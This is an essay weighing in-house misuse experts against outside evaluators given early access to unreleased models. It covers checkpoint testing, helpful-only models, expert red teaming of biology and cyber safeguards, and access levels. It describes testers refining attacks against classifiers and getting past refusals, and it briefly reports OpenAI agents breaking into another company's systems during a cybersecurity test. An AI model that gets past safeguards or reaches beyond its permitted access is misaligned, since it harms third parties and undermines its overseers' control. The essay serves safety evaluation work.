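# Early access to unreleased AI models as the case for employing misuse experts in-house

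## How AI models are tested for misuse while they are being trained

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ misuse experts, who are specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. The companies also give unreleased models to outside partners, including contractors, non-profit evaluators, national laboratories and government institutes, whose specialists do much the same work. One argument for employing experts in-house is that they can test a model while the company is still training it and again after each change, whereas an outside partner may get it late and for a limited period. Whether this is the main reason to have them on staff depends partly on what there is to test at each stage of a model's development and how long the tests take.

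### From training data to general release

A company first chooses the text from which the model will learn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the models, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models as sources. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data. There is no model to question yet, but a biologist could advise on which documents teach a dangerous skill and check that advice by comparing small models trained with and without those documents.

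In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across the whole collection, and the company saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). A checkpoint from this stage tends to continue a text rather than answer a request, so a specialist learns little by talking to it. Automated questions work better, and comparing scores from successive checkpoints shows whether a capability is growing. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes evaluations that run during training for this purpose. Anthropic also tests several checkpoints during training and bases its final judgement on the last one and the trend leading up to it.

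Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The model also learns to refuse requests at this stage. In biology, it is hard to decide which requests it should refuse, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones at a high level, without step-by-step instructions or help with laboratory problems. A misuse expert can test which requests the model refuses in practice and whether its other answers reveal too much. Anyone can see whether a model refused, but it takes a virologist to notice that a seemingly vague answer contains the one detail a novice would have missed.

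A model that refuses to answer a question may well know the answer, so refusals make its abilities harder to measure. Companies therefore post-train a "helpful-only" version of the model to answer any request, including harmful ones. Experts can then concentrate on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint in its expert red teaming, its uplift trials and some of its automated biology tests. That checkpoint still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

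Shortly before launch, experts can repeat the earlier tests on the release candidate, the checkpoint the company intends to release, to see whether the results still hold. By then, testers may already have made the important finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, announced that after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on which capabilities call for which protections. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was strengthening safeguards across all stages of training. The company also delayed parts of the model's development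 and release before confirming the critical rating on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first public warning.

Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a model. They include the model's trained refusals and several layers outside the model, such as account monitoring, limits on who gets access, and classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. Companies can build these outer layers while training continues, so this stage overlaps with the earlier ones. Experts test the assembled system by trying to get past its safeguards, and OpenAI found few people with both of the skills this requires. Most people who are good at breaking safeguards cannot tell whether the biological information they extract is dangerous, and most biologists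 have little practice at breaking safeguards. OpenAI therefore paired the two groups in teams for its most sophisticated tests.

Testers can also find out which safeguard stops a request by sending it to versions of the same checkpoint with different safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a version of OpenAI's model with all the safeguards meant for the public, one without the biology classifiers, and one with neither classifiers nor trained refusals in biology.

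Developers often release a model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers first and to other defenders later. A limited release lets experts see how specialists use the model before the wider public has the same freedom. Safeguards also change after general release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many harmless ones were triggering the safeguards. Virology and toxicology requests with possible harmful uses stayed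 blocked. Developers therefore still need people after launch who can tell harmless requests from potentially harmful ones.

### Kinds of test and how long they take

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, gives rough durations for each kind of test. The institute published them after about a year of testing and before it took its present name in February 2025, so they are old for this field, but they are still useful for comparing one kind of test with another.

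Automated question sets are the quickest kind of test. Specialists write the questions and a marking scheme in advance, and a program puts the questions to the model and grades the answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virology, partly through images. Human experts averaged 22% on it and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The AI Security Institute allowed a few days to run tests like these, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. More recently, SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later.

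Automated tests are fast, but an exam score is weak evidence of what a person could do with the model's help, and the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Further gains also become hard to interpret once models score far above the experts. Some newer tests therefore use questions whose answers nobody has published. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights one in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

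In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's own security staff ran longer attempts. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so the result was not the full success that an automated grader might have recorded. They told the model to try again on the official release, which took another 12 hours.

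Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while tests run by OpenAI's staff produced working attacks on a browser and on a hardened operating system. These results do not contradict each other, because the targets and set-ups differed. OpenAI's staff ran Astra at a very high reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents, and pushing the model this hard may explain part of the difference.

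In expert red teaming, specialists make open-ended attempts to obtain dangerous help from the model and then judge what they got. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI calls some of this work "subject-matter expert probing" and keeps "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, experts rated the help they received on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Anthropic reported that two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. With panels this small, one reviewer can change the overall result considerably. The AI Security Institute said that testing that includes some red teaming takes one to two weeks and a full exercise takes several weeks, and noted that testers usually try each scenario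 only once.

Anthropic has also run timed exercises on harmless problems that call for similar skills. In one, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant pathologists' plans from those of the general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic repeated the format with Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of that model's system card, quotes the graders' estimate that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, although no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next danger threshold, but complained that nobody had specified what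 score would have crossed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. More time with the model would not settle the first complaint, because someone has to decide beforehand what result would count as alarming.

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people who had used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. A plan is still some way from a working weapon. Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight participants and basic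 procedures. It found no sign of uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well, and eight people are too few to show much either way.

The two days cover only the participants' work. Someone also has to recruit the groups, design a task that is realistic without being harmful, and find specialists to grade the results, which is why the AI Security Institute counted uplift trials among the tests that can take several weeks. To produce results before launch, a trial that long generally has to begin on an early version of the model. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes a trial in which employees and outside participants recruited through the firm Sepal AI worked with preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Outsiders can therefore take part in a trial on an unreleased model if the company gives them access. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that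 do not advance the state of the art, on the grounds that the result would probably not change its assessment.

### Who does the testing

Staff do most of the misuse testing during training, at least at Anthropic, which ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Its Frontier Red Team studies what models can do in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and its Safeguards team watches for misuse on the company's platforms. OpenAI's Preparedness team runs the evaluations that the company's Preparedness Framework calls for. Google DeepMind staff do equivalent work under its Frontier Safety Framework.

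The outside partners include SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, and Irregular, which tests offensive cyber capabilities. The consultancy Deloitte helped to develop some of the virology tasks that Anthropic uses. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), test models for their governments under voluntary agreements with the companies. Los Alamos, one of the US national laboratories that contribute, worked with OpenAI on how AI performs in laboratory settings. For nuclear weapons, Anthropic left the red teaming to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, which tested Claude in a classified environment because the information was so sensitive. Early access alone would not have let ordinary company staff do this nuclear testing.

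Among other non-profits, METR mainly measures how much a model can do on its own, and Apollo Research mainly looks for deception. Neither focuses on misuse, but their access to unreleased models is the best documented of any outside group's, so it is useful evidence of how much time outsiders get.

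## The case for staff experts: earlier models and more rounds of testing

Company documents contain parts of an argument for having employees do this work, but do not state it in full. The argument below is a reconstruction from those parts.

1. Dangerous abilities appear in a model before its training ends, so experts have something to find well before the release candidate exists.
2. The earlier a company starts on a fix, the less the fix costs and the deeper it can go.
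3. Finding and fixing a problem takes several test cycles. In each cycle, experts probe the model and analyse the result, the company makes a change, and the experts test again.
4. Only staff can begin at the first checkpoint worth testing and talk every day to the people training the model.
5. Staff therefore complete more cycles than any outside partner could, and this head start is the main reason to employ misuse experts.

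Anthropic came close to making this case in its March 2025 account of its Frontier Red Team. It argued that the team helps the company move faster, because staff write the test plans in advance and the company has already committed to stronger security if a model reaches certain abilities. It also planned to test more often and automate more of the work, and expected this to reveal risks earlier. But Anthropic did not argue that only employees could do this. It said that analysis from the British and American government institutes helped it decide how much protection Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed, and it called for closer work with governments.

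### Why an early start could matter

Under some of the companies' own rules, a test of the release candidate would come too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. The company must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards, so it can follow the rule only if someone tests checkpoints.

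Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, contained a similar rule about theft. If Anthropic had a model that needed stricter security than the company could yet provide, it would pause training any other model that became as capable. A dangerous model is a risk even before launch, because someone who steals a checkpoint gets the model without the company's classifiers and account monitoring.

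It is less clear how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. In the year to March 2025, Anthropic's models went from scoring below virology experts on SecureBio's troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they went from solving about 5% to about a third. These figures compare successive models, so they do not show when in training the gains came. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the non-profit SaferAI, cites research on changes during training. In that research, in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. The paper concludes that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less. In-context learning is a general skill, so the example makes a sudden jump in virology or hacking plausible but does not show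 how often one happens.

Finding a problem early also gives the company more ways to respond. While post-training continues, it can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. A few days before launch, it may be able to change only the safeguards around the model unless it postpones the release. OpenAI made most of its cybersecurity improvements for GPT-5.6 in the systems around the model, but for Astra it put more work into training the model itself. On a set of prompts written to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

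The outer safeguards also take time to build. Under its framework, OpenAI starts building them once a model looks likely to cross a danger threshold, without waiting for a formal decision that the model has crossed it.

However, early testing does little to help a company keep dangerous documents out of the training data, which is the most fundamental fix. The company has to do this before pretraining, when there is no checkpoint to test. Anything experts find during post-training comes too late for that model unless the company is willing to repeat pretraining. Experts can help choose the data, but for that they need access to the documents rather than an early model.

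One round of testing is rarely enough, because a change that fixes one problem can bring back another. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier testing periods on Astra to check that its safeguards still stopped them, and then began new attacks. OpenAI used automated attackers, which are models that try to break another model's safeguards, to run new rounds. A company can therefore repeat part of the testing without taking up an expert's time.

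Experts are harder to do without when someone has to judge the answers. In Anthropic's red teaming of Mythos 5.1, reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them into their plans. If expert judgement is the slow step, the number of testing rounds depends on when the experts can start and how long each judgement takes.

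The claim that only staff can start this early is weaker. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, July 2025). UK AISI and the American institute that became US CAISI both received these versions, and their tests covered biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also has outside evaluators test different versions of its models, with and without the training that makes them refuse. Staff may usually start first, but companies can choose to let outsiders start early too.

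OpenAI's written procedure tends to bring outsiders in later. Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI works with third parties if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A partner who waits for all these steps will start well after the company's own staff. The delay comes from the order of the steps, and OpenAI did not follow that order when it shared early versions of o3.

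### Company rules on testing during training

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they usually called for testing during training, before deployment and after it. Some early policies also set intervals between tests, measured in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. If a model performs as well as an older design would have with four times the computing power, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

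OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at every twofold increase. SaferAI preferred this to Anthropic's fourfold interval because a dangerous ability could emerge between two widely spaced tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy kept the fourfold interval, calling for a full assessment after either that increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic hoped to finish each assessment within about a month. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

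The companies have since moved away from fixed intervals. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, is that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. That makes computing power a poor guide to when a model needs another test. OpenAI responded by relying more on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and by checking those tests with periodic deep dives. Its 2025 framework calls for tests during development as well as before release but sets no frequency. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company selects a checkpoint to assess.

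OpenAI reported results for more than one checkpoint of its o1 model in December 2024. It is now rewriting its safety framework, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes plans to introduce security and alignment safeguards earlier in development.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies its risk checks to "various checkpoints" throughout development. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. For later versions, it checks at the end of a post-training run whether the model has improved meaningfully on the last fully assessed version. This check relies on general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and Google may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. The check therefore does not need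 a biologist every time.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a risk report every three to six months but sets no timetable for tests. The company's own subject-matter experts carry out the assessments and draft the report. In practice, its staff do test several checkpoints, but the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent about which one the experts used. According to the summary, all the risk evaluations used the final checkpoint, but the biology section refers to an earlier helpful-only one. The more detailed account is probably correct. Neither passage gives the dates or the number of rounds, so the card is good evidence that Anthropic tests early but weak evidence that its experts complete many cycles.

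Tests at intervals leave gaps in which a model can cross a danger threshold unnoticed. Google's "alert thresholds" are meant to give warning if a model could reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google works out how close it is to that level, with help from internal and external experts as needed, and prepares a response. If progress speeds up and the safety margin no longer looks adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked testers to forecast how much a model would improve before the next round. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger protections were in place.

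The necessary margin depends on how often the company tests. If a model's score on a dangerous task rises by *r* points a week and *T* weeks pass between tests, the alert has to go off at least *r* × *T* points below the danger level. If the score rises by two points a week, for example, testing every four weeks requires a margin of eight points, and weekly testing requires two. A company that tests often can let a model come closer to the danger level before slowing down, which may be part of what Anthropic meant when it said its team speeds up development. Most of these tests would be automated, so the company would get the same benefit if an outside specialist had written the questions.

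### How many test cycles fit before release

A simple calculation helps to separate the value of an early start from the value of being an employee:

complete cycles = ⌊usable days ÷ days per cycle⌋

The half-brackets mean that the result is rounded down, because an unfinished cycle does not count. Suppose 60 days pass between the first useful checkpoint and release, and staff can use all of them. One outside partner has a standing agreement and loses only the first five days. A standing agreement is a contract that covers many models, so the two sides don't have to negotiate each time. Another outside partner has a single access window of eight days. These figures and the cycle lengths are illustrative. A three-day cycle could represent a round of automated tests, a ten-day cycle a round of expert red teaming, and a 25-day cycle an uplift trial.

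| Tester | Usable days | 3-day cycles | 10-day cycles | 25-day cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Partner with a standing agreement | 55 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Partner with one 8-day window | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With ten-day cycles, staff complete six more cycles than the partner with the short window. A standing agreement would let that partner complete five of those six. With three-day cycles, it would let the partner complete 16 of the 18 missing cycles, and with 25-day cycles, both of the missing two. In this example, most of the gap therefore comes from the start date and the length of the window, and little comes from employment itself.

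A short delay matters more when the schedule is tight. If only 20 days separate the first useful checkpoint from release, staff complete two ten-day cycles, while a partner who loses five days completes one.

A partner that scores zero may still have time in eight days to find and report a serious problem, even if it never gets to test the fix. The company can test the fix itself or use the finding on its next model. Anthropic planned to do the latter with its findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release in April 2026. The first cycle will probably catch the most obvious problems, so going from none to one should matter more than going from five to six.

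The calculation assumes that staff and outsiders work at the same speed, but daily contact with the people training the model could make staff faster. An outside partner may have to write up a finding, send it through a secure channel and wait for a new checkpoint. If this adds two days to each of the partner's cycles, then under the standing agreement the partner completes 11 rounds of automated tests, compared with 20 for staff, and four rounds of red teaming, compared with six. Both still complete two uplift trials.

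Being an employee therefore helps most with the quickest tests, which least need an expert once someone has written the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI already run SecureBio's virology questions on their own models, so they can draw on those specialists' knowledge at any checkpoint without sharing the model outside the company. Red teaming requires the expert to be present, so losing two of six rounds matters, and the eight-day window would mean losing all six.

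### What evidence could test the argument

The claim that staff start first is the easiest to check, because companies and outside partners sometimes publish the dates of access. Comparing results from an early checkpoint with results from the released model can test the claim that dangerous abilities show up early enough for a head start to help. If the results differ widely, a head start is less useful, however many rounds of testing it allows. System cards and testers' reports can show whether a problem took several rounds to fix, if they describe what changed between rounds.

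The claim that early fixes are cheaper is harder to establish. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models during development adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. That estimate covers one safeguard, and a fair test would also need the cost of adding it later. Access dates also don't show whether the head start is the main reason to employ experts, because staff could start testing weeks before anyone else and still be more valuable to the company for other work.

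## The opposing case: outside experts can do the same if given the access

People who favour wider outside testing can accept most of the argument for staff experts, but not its claim that only staff can start at the first checkpoint worth testing. A staff biologist can test that checkpoint because the company has provided an account on its internal systems, and the company could give an outside partner one too. On this view, the value of a head start is a reason to give experts early access, and hiring them is only one way to do that.

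Companies already give some outsiders early access to their models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, reports that third parties can often only send the model questions, and that their access "remains dependent on developer discretion". This discretion supports the opposing case because a company can expand outsiders' access without hiring anyone, but the main weakness of the case is that the company can later withdraw that access.

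### What outside partners would need

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of such access. It aims to make outside tests of dangerous capabilities more reliable, and it divides access into three parts: what a partner can do with the model, what the company tells the partner about it, and how much time the partner has. It does not discuss whether companies should hire experts.

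A partner with "black-box" access sends the model questions and reads its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets the partner train the model further on its own data. "White-box" access extends to all of the model's internal calculations.

Information about a model helps a partner interpret the model's behavior. A model may fail to answer a dangerous question because it lacks the information or because the company instructed it not to in the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. A partner who has read the system prompt can often tell which. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to share information about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results.

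They argue that a partner with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed. The parts of access also depend on each other, since detailed documents are of little use to a partner who has no time to read them.

They combine the three parts into three access levels, each adding to the one before. At every level, they assume at least 20 business days, the period considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

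| Level | What the partner can do with the model | What the company shares |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it and read its reasoning; use earlier checkpoints and helpful-only models; switch classifiers on and off | Topics included in and excluded from training, the system prompt, a general account of internal results, and how the safeguards work |
| AL2 | Train it on the partner's own data; see word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Detailed test methods and the settings used when the model runs |
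| AL3 | See all its internal calculations; train it towards a goal the partner chooses; inspect the classifiers directly | Full test reports and transcripts, the make-up of the training data, and internal access rules |

The lowest level of access includes checkpoints and helpful-only models, the two things a misuse expert most needs to start early. An outside biologist could therefore do much of a staff biologist's work without seeing the model's internals. The AI Security Institute concluded from its testing that independent evaluators need a helpful-only model alongside the normal one.

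Charnock and colleagues think the second level is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies today. They match the levels to three standards in the European code but acknowledge that the code, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it, allows other readings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the levels but puts the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning in the second, so two companies could promise first-level access and mean different things.

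Whether a partner needs the deeper levels of access depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with varying access to a model's internals, numbers of questions and computing power. Extra questions and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for another. Seeing a single internal layer helped the auditor most in catching lies told by four language models.

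None of these tasks involved biology or hacking. The experiments also tested depth of access, so they cannot show how much an early start helps. They do suggest that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals could sometimes offset this by giving a partner more queries or computing power. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful. They accept that richer information can partly make up for a short access window, but not that one aspect of access can generally replace another.

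### Two collaborations in 2025

The best evidence that outsiders can work almost like staff comes from two government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began red teaming the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and GPT-5. It continued through their launches in July and August, and OpenAI did not tie it to either one.

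OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards, and the internal rules that define biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. These advantages, which a real attacker would not have, let the testers find weaknesses faster.

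UK AISI's team combined biosecurity specialists with people skilled at breaking safeguards, much like the pairs OpenAI formed for its own tests. The team attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the team attacked again. The two sides met about once a week, sometimes with the engineers responsible for a particular problem. OpenAI also built special configurations for testing in response to UK AISI's findings.

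UK AISI's findings led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general way past them required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

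This is close to the work that supporters of in-house experts say should be done by employees. Weekly meetings from May to August would have allowed perhaps ten rounds of testing, although OpenAI gives no count. But all the fixes OpenAI lists changed the systems around the main model, and none involved retraining it. The collaboration therefore shows that outsiders can take part in rapid work on those surrounding safeguards. It is weaker evidence that they can influence a model's training, where starting early should help most.

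Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes consultations with the two institutes that grew over about a year into access at various stages of model development. The institutes tested several early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including some for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and went on to test later versions.

Anthropic gave testers models with every degree of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. Testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. They could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts, and they received documents on the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the requests Anthropic prohibited. Anthropic thought this helped them concentrate on the most valuable targets. The company and its partners were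 in contact every day at critical times.

The institutes found a range of weaknesses before and after deployment, and Anthropic fixed some of them individually. One finding was more serious because it exposed a whole class of weaknesses, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address that class.

Outside experts can therefore also have daily contact with the people making the changes. But Anthropic's partners probably talked mainly to the people who built the classifiers, and a biologist who wants to change how the model learns to refuse would need the same contact with the team that trains it.

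### Fast fixes after release and an older example

US CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how quickly a company can act on an outsider's finding. In July 2025, its specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents found two new security flaws in the product. They first thought an attacker could not exploit the flaws, but further analysis showed that a skilled one could. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

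CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but did its red teaming on the released product. The flaws were therefore open to attackers until CAISI found them, though early access may have helped the team find them sooner. The case is better evidence for direct communication with the developer than for early access. It also concerned the security of a product's users, which is a different problem from a model helping someone build a weapon.

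Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public product. They helped Anthropic define which information is dangerous and how accurate it has to be to cause harm, and they learned to get past the model's refusals.

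The experts found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, and that larger models did so more often. Anthropic then found that simple changes to training reduced harmful answers by helping the model distinguish harmful from harmless uses of biology. It also found that filters made it harder to collect the long chain of correct information an attacker would need. Anthropic had put both measures into its public model by the time it published the account in July 2023.

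Spread over six months, 150 hours is about six hours a week for the whole group. Outside specialists could therefore contribute to training changes without working at the company full time, at least when the models were much weaker and obvious problems had yet to be found. But Anthropic announced that it was hiring to build up its own team, and it also called for new third parties to carry out national security evaluations.

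### Whether smaller groups could get the same

UK AISI and US CAISI are unusual partners because they have the standing of governments and a knowledge of national security that both companies valued. OpenAI did custom engineering for UK AISI, and the work went on for months. A university laboratory with two virologists has the virology expertise but may not be able to offer government standing, national security knowledge or months of work.

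The accounts of both collaborations also come from the companies, which chose what to publish and had an interest in showing that the work went well. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* independently confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that its work led to security improvements. Both statements are brief and refer readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies are therefore the main source for the number of reports, the pace of meetings and the speed of the fixes.

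Smaller groups have obtained some of the same access. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the biology safeguards. According to a comment on *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from 2026, METR has stated publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for pre-release testing. Evidently, partners other than governments can receive such models. Months of weekly meetings and custom test configurations are harder to offer widely, because they take up the time of the engineers who build the safeguards. A company could provide this support to two or three partners, but probably not to twenty.

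The supply of outside experts is limited too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on testers who work inside the company, warns that few organisations are qualified for such work and that those that take it on may have to move people off pre-release testing. The paper expects demand to increase the supply over time, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But even with funding, training a new virologist takes a long time, and a company that hires an existing expert leaves the outside groups with one fewer.

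Some people inside the companies have doubted that outsiders would be as good even with access. In a discussion of the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one participant recalled a company employee saying that outside evaluators were "very slow" and that staff were far better at elicitation. This is a second-hand remark from one unnamed person, and it predates the 2025 collaborations. It also doesn't show how much of the slowness came from the outsiders themselves and how much from having to learn an unfamiliar model in a short access window. Longer access would help only with the latter.

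### Leaks and staff time

Companies have reasons to be cautious about who sees an unreleased model. In a report for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert list risks that include theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after a test has ended. They found that companies restrict access because of such worries, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They wrote the report after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. The report covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it is most relevant to those smaller groups.

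In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues acknowledge similar risks. A dishonest partner could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and one who works with several companies could accidentally carry technical knowledge between them. They reply that companies can keep the model on their own servers and let partners use it through a controlled connection. They also recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of what each partner did, and supervised rooms for the most sensitive documents. They think these measures would probably be enough, since other industries, such as banking and drug manufacturing, already use them. But those industries do not usually give inspectors a tool that could help cause mass casualties, so their experience is less reassuring about helpful-only models than about trade secrets.

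An evaluator's security also matters. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes code names for developers, approved devices, a log of mistakes and near misses, and certification under SOC 2 Type I, a standard audit of an organisation's security controls. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A group with ten employees would struggle to maintain the same defences, and a company might reasonably insist that the group test the model on company premises.

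Staff can leak secrets too. Charnock and colleagues point out in their later paper that an employee may be able to move straight to a competitor, while a company can require an outside partner to wait before doing so. With strong enough restrictions, an outsider could be less likely to leak secrets. The comparison is fair for trade secrets, but a company can also watch its employees for years before trusting them with its most dangerous models.

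The other worry is staff time, because someone has to vet the partners, set up their accounts, answer their questions and supervise sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies follow common standards, so that they spend less time negotiating terms, and appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. The later paper adds that much of the preparation resembles what a company does for a new employee. Staff time is therefore a weaker reason to prefer hiring, since a new biologist would also need vetting, equipment and training. But a company does this work once for an employee who stays, and has to repeat it if it brings in a different partner for each model.

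### Outside partners with nearly the access of staff

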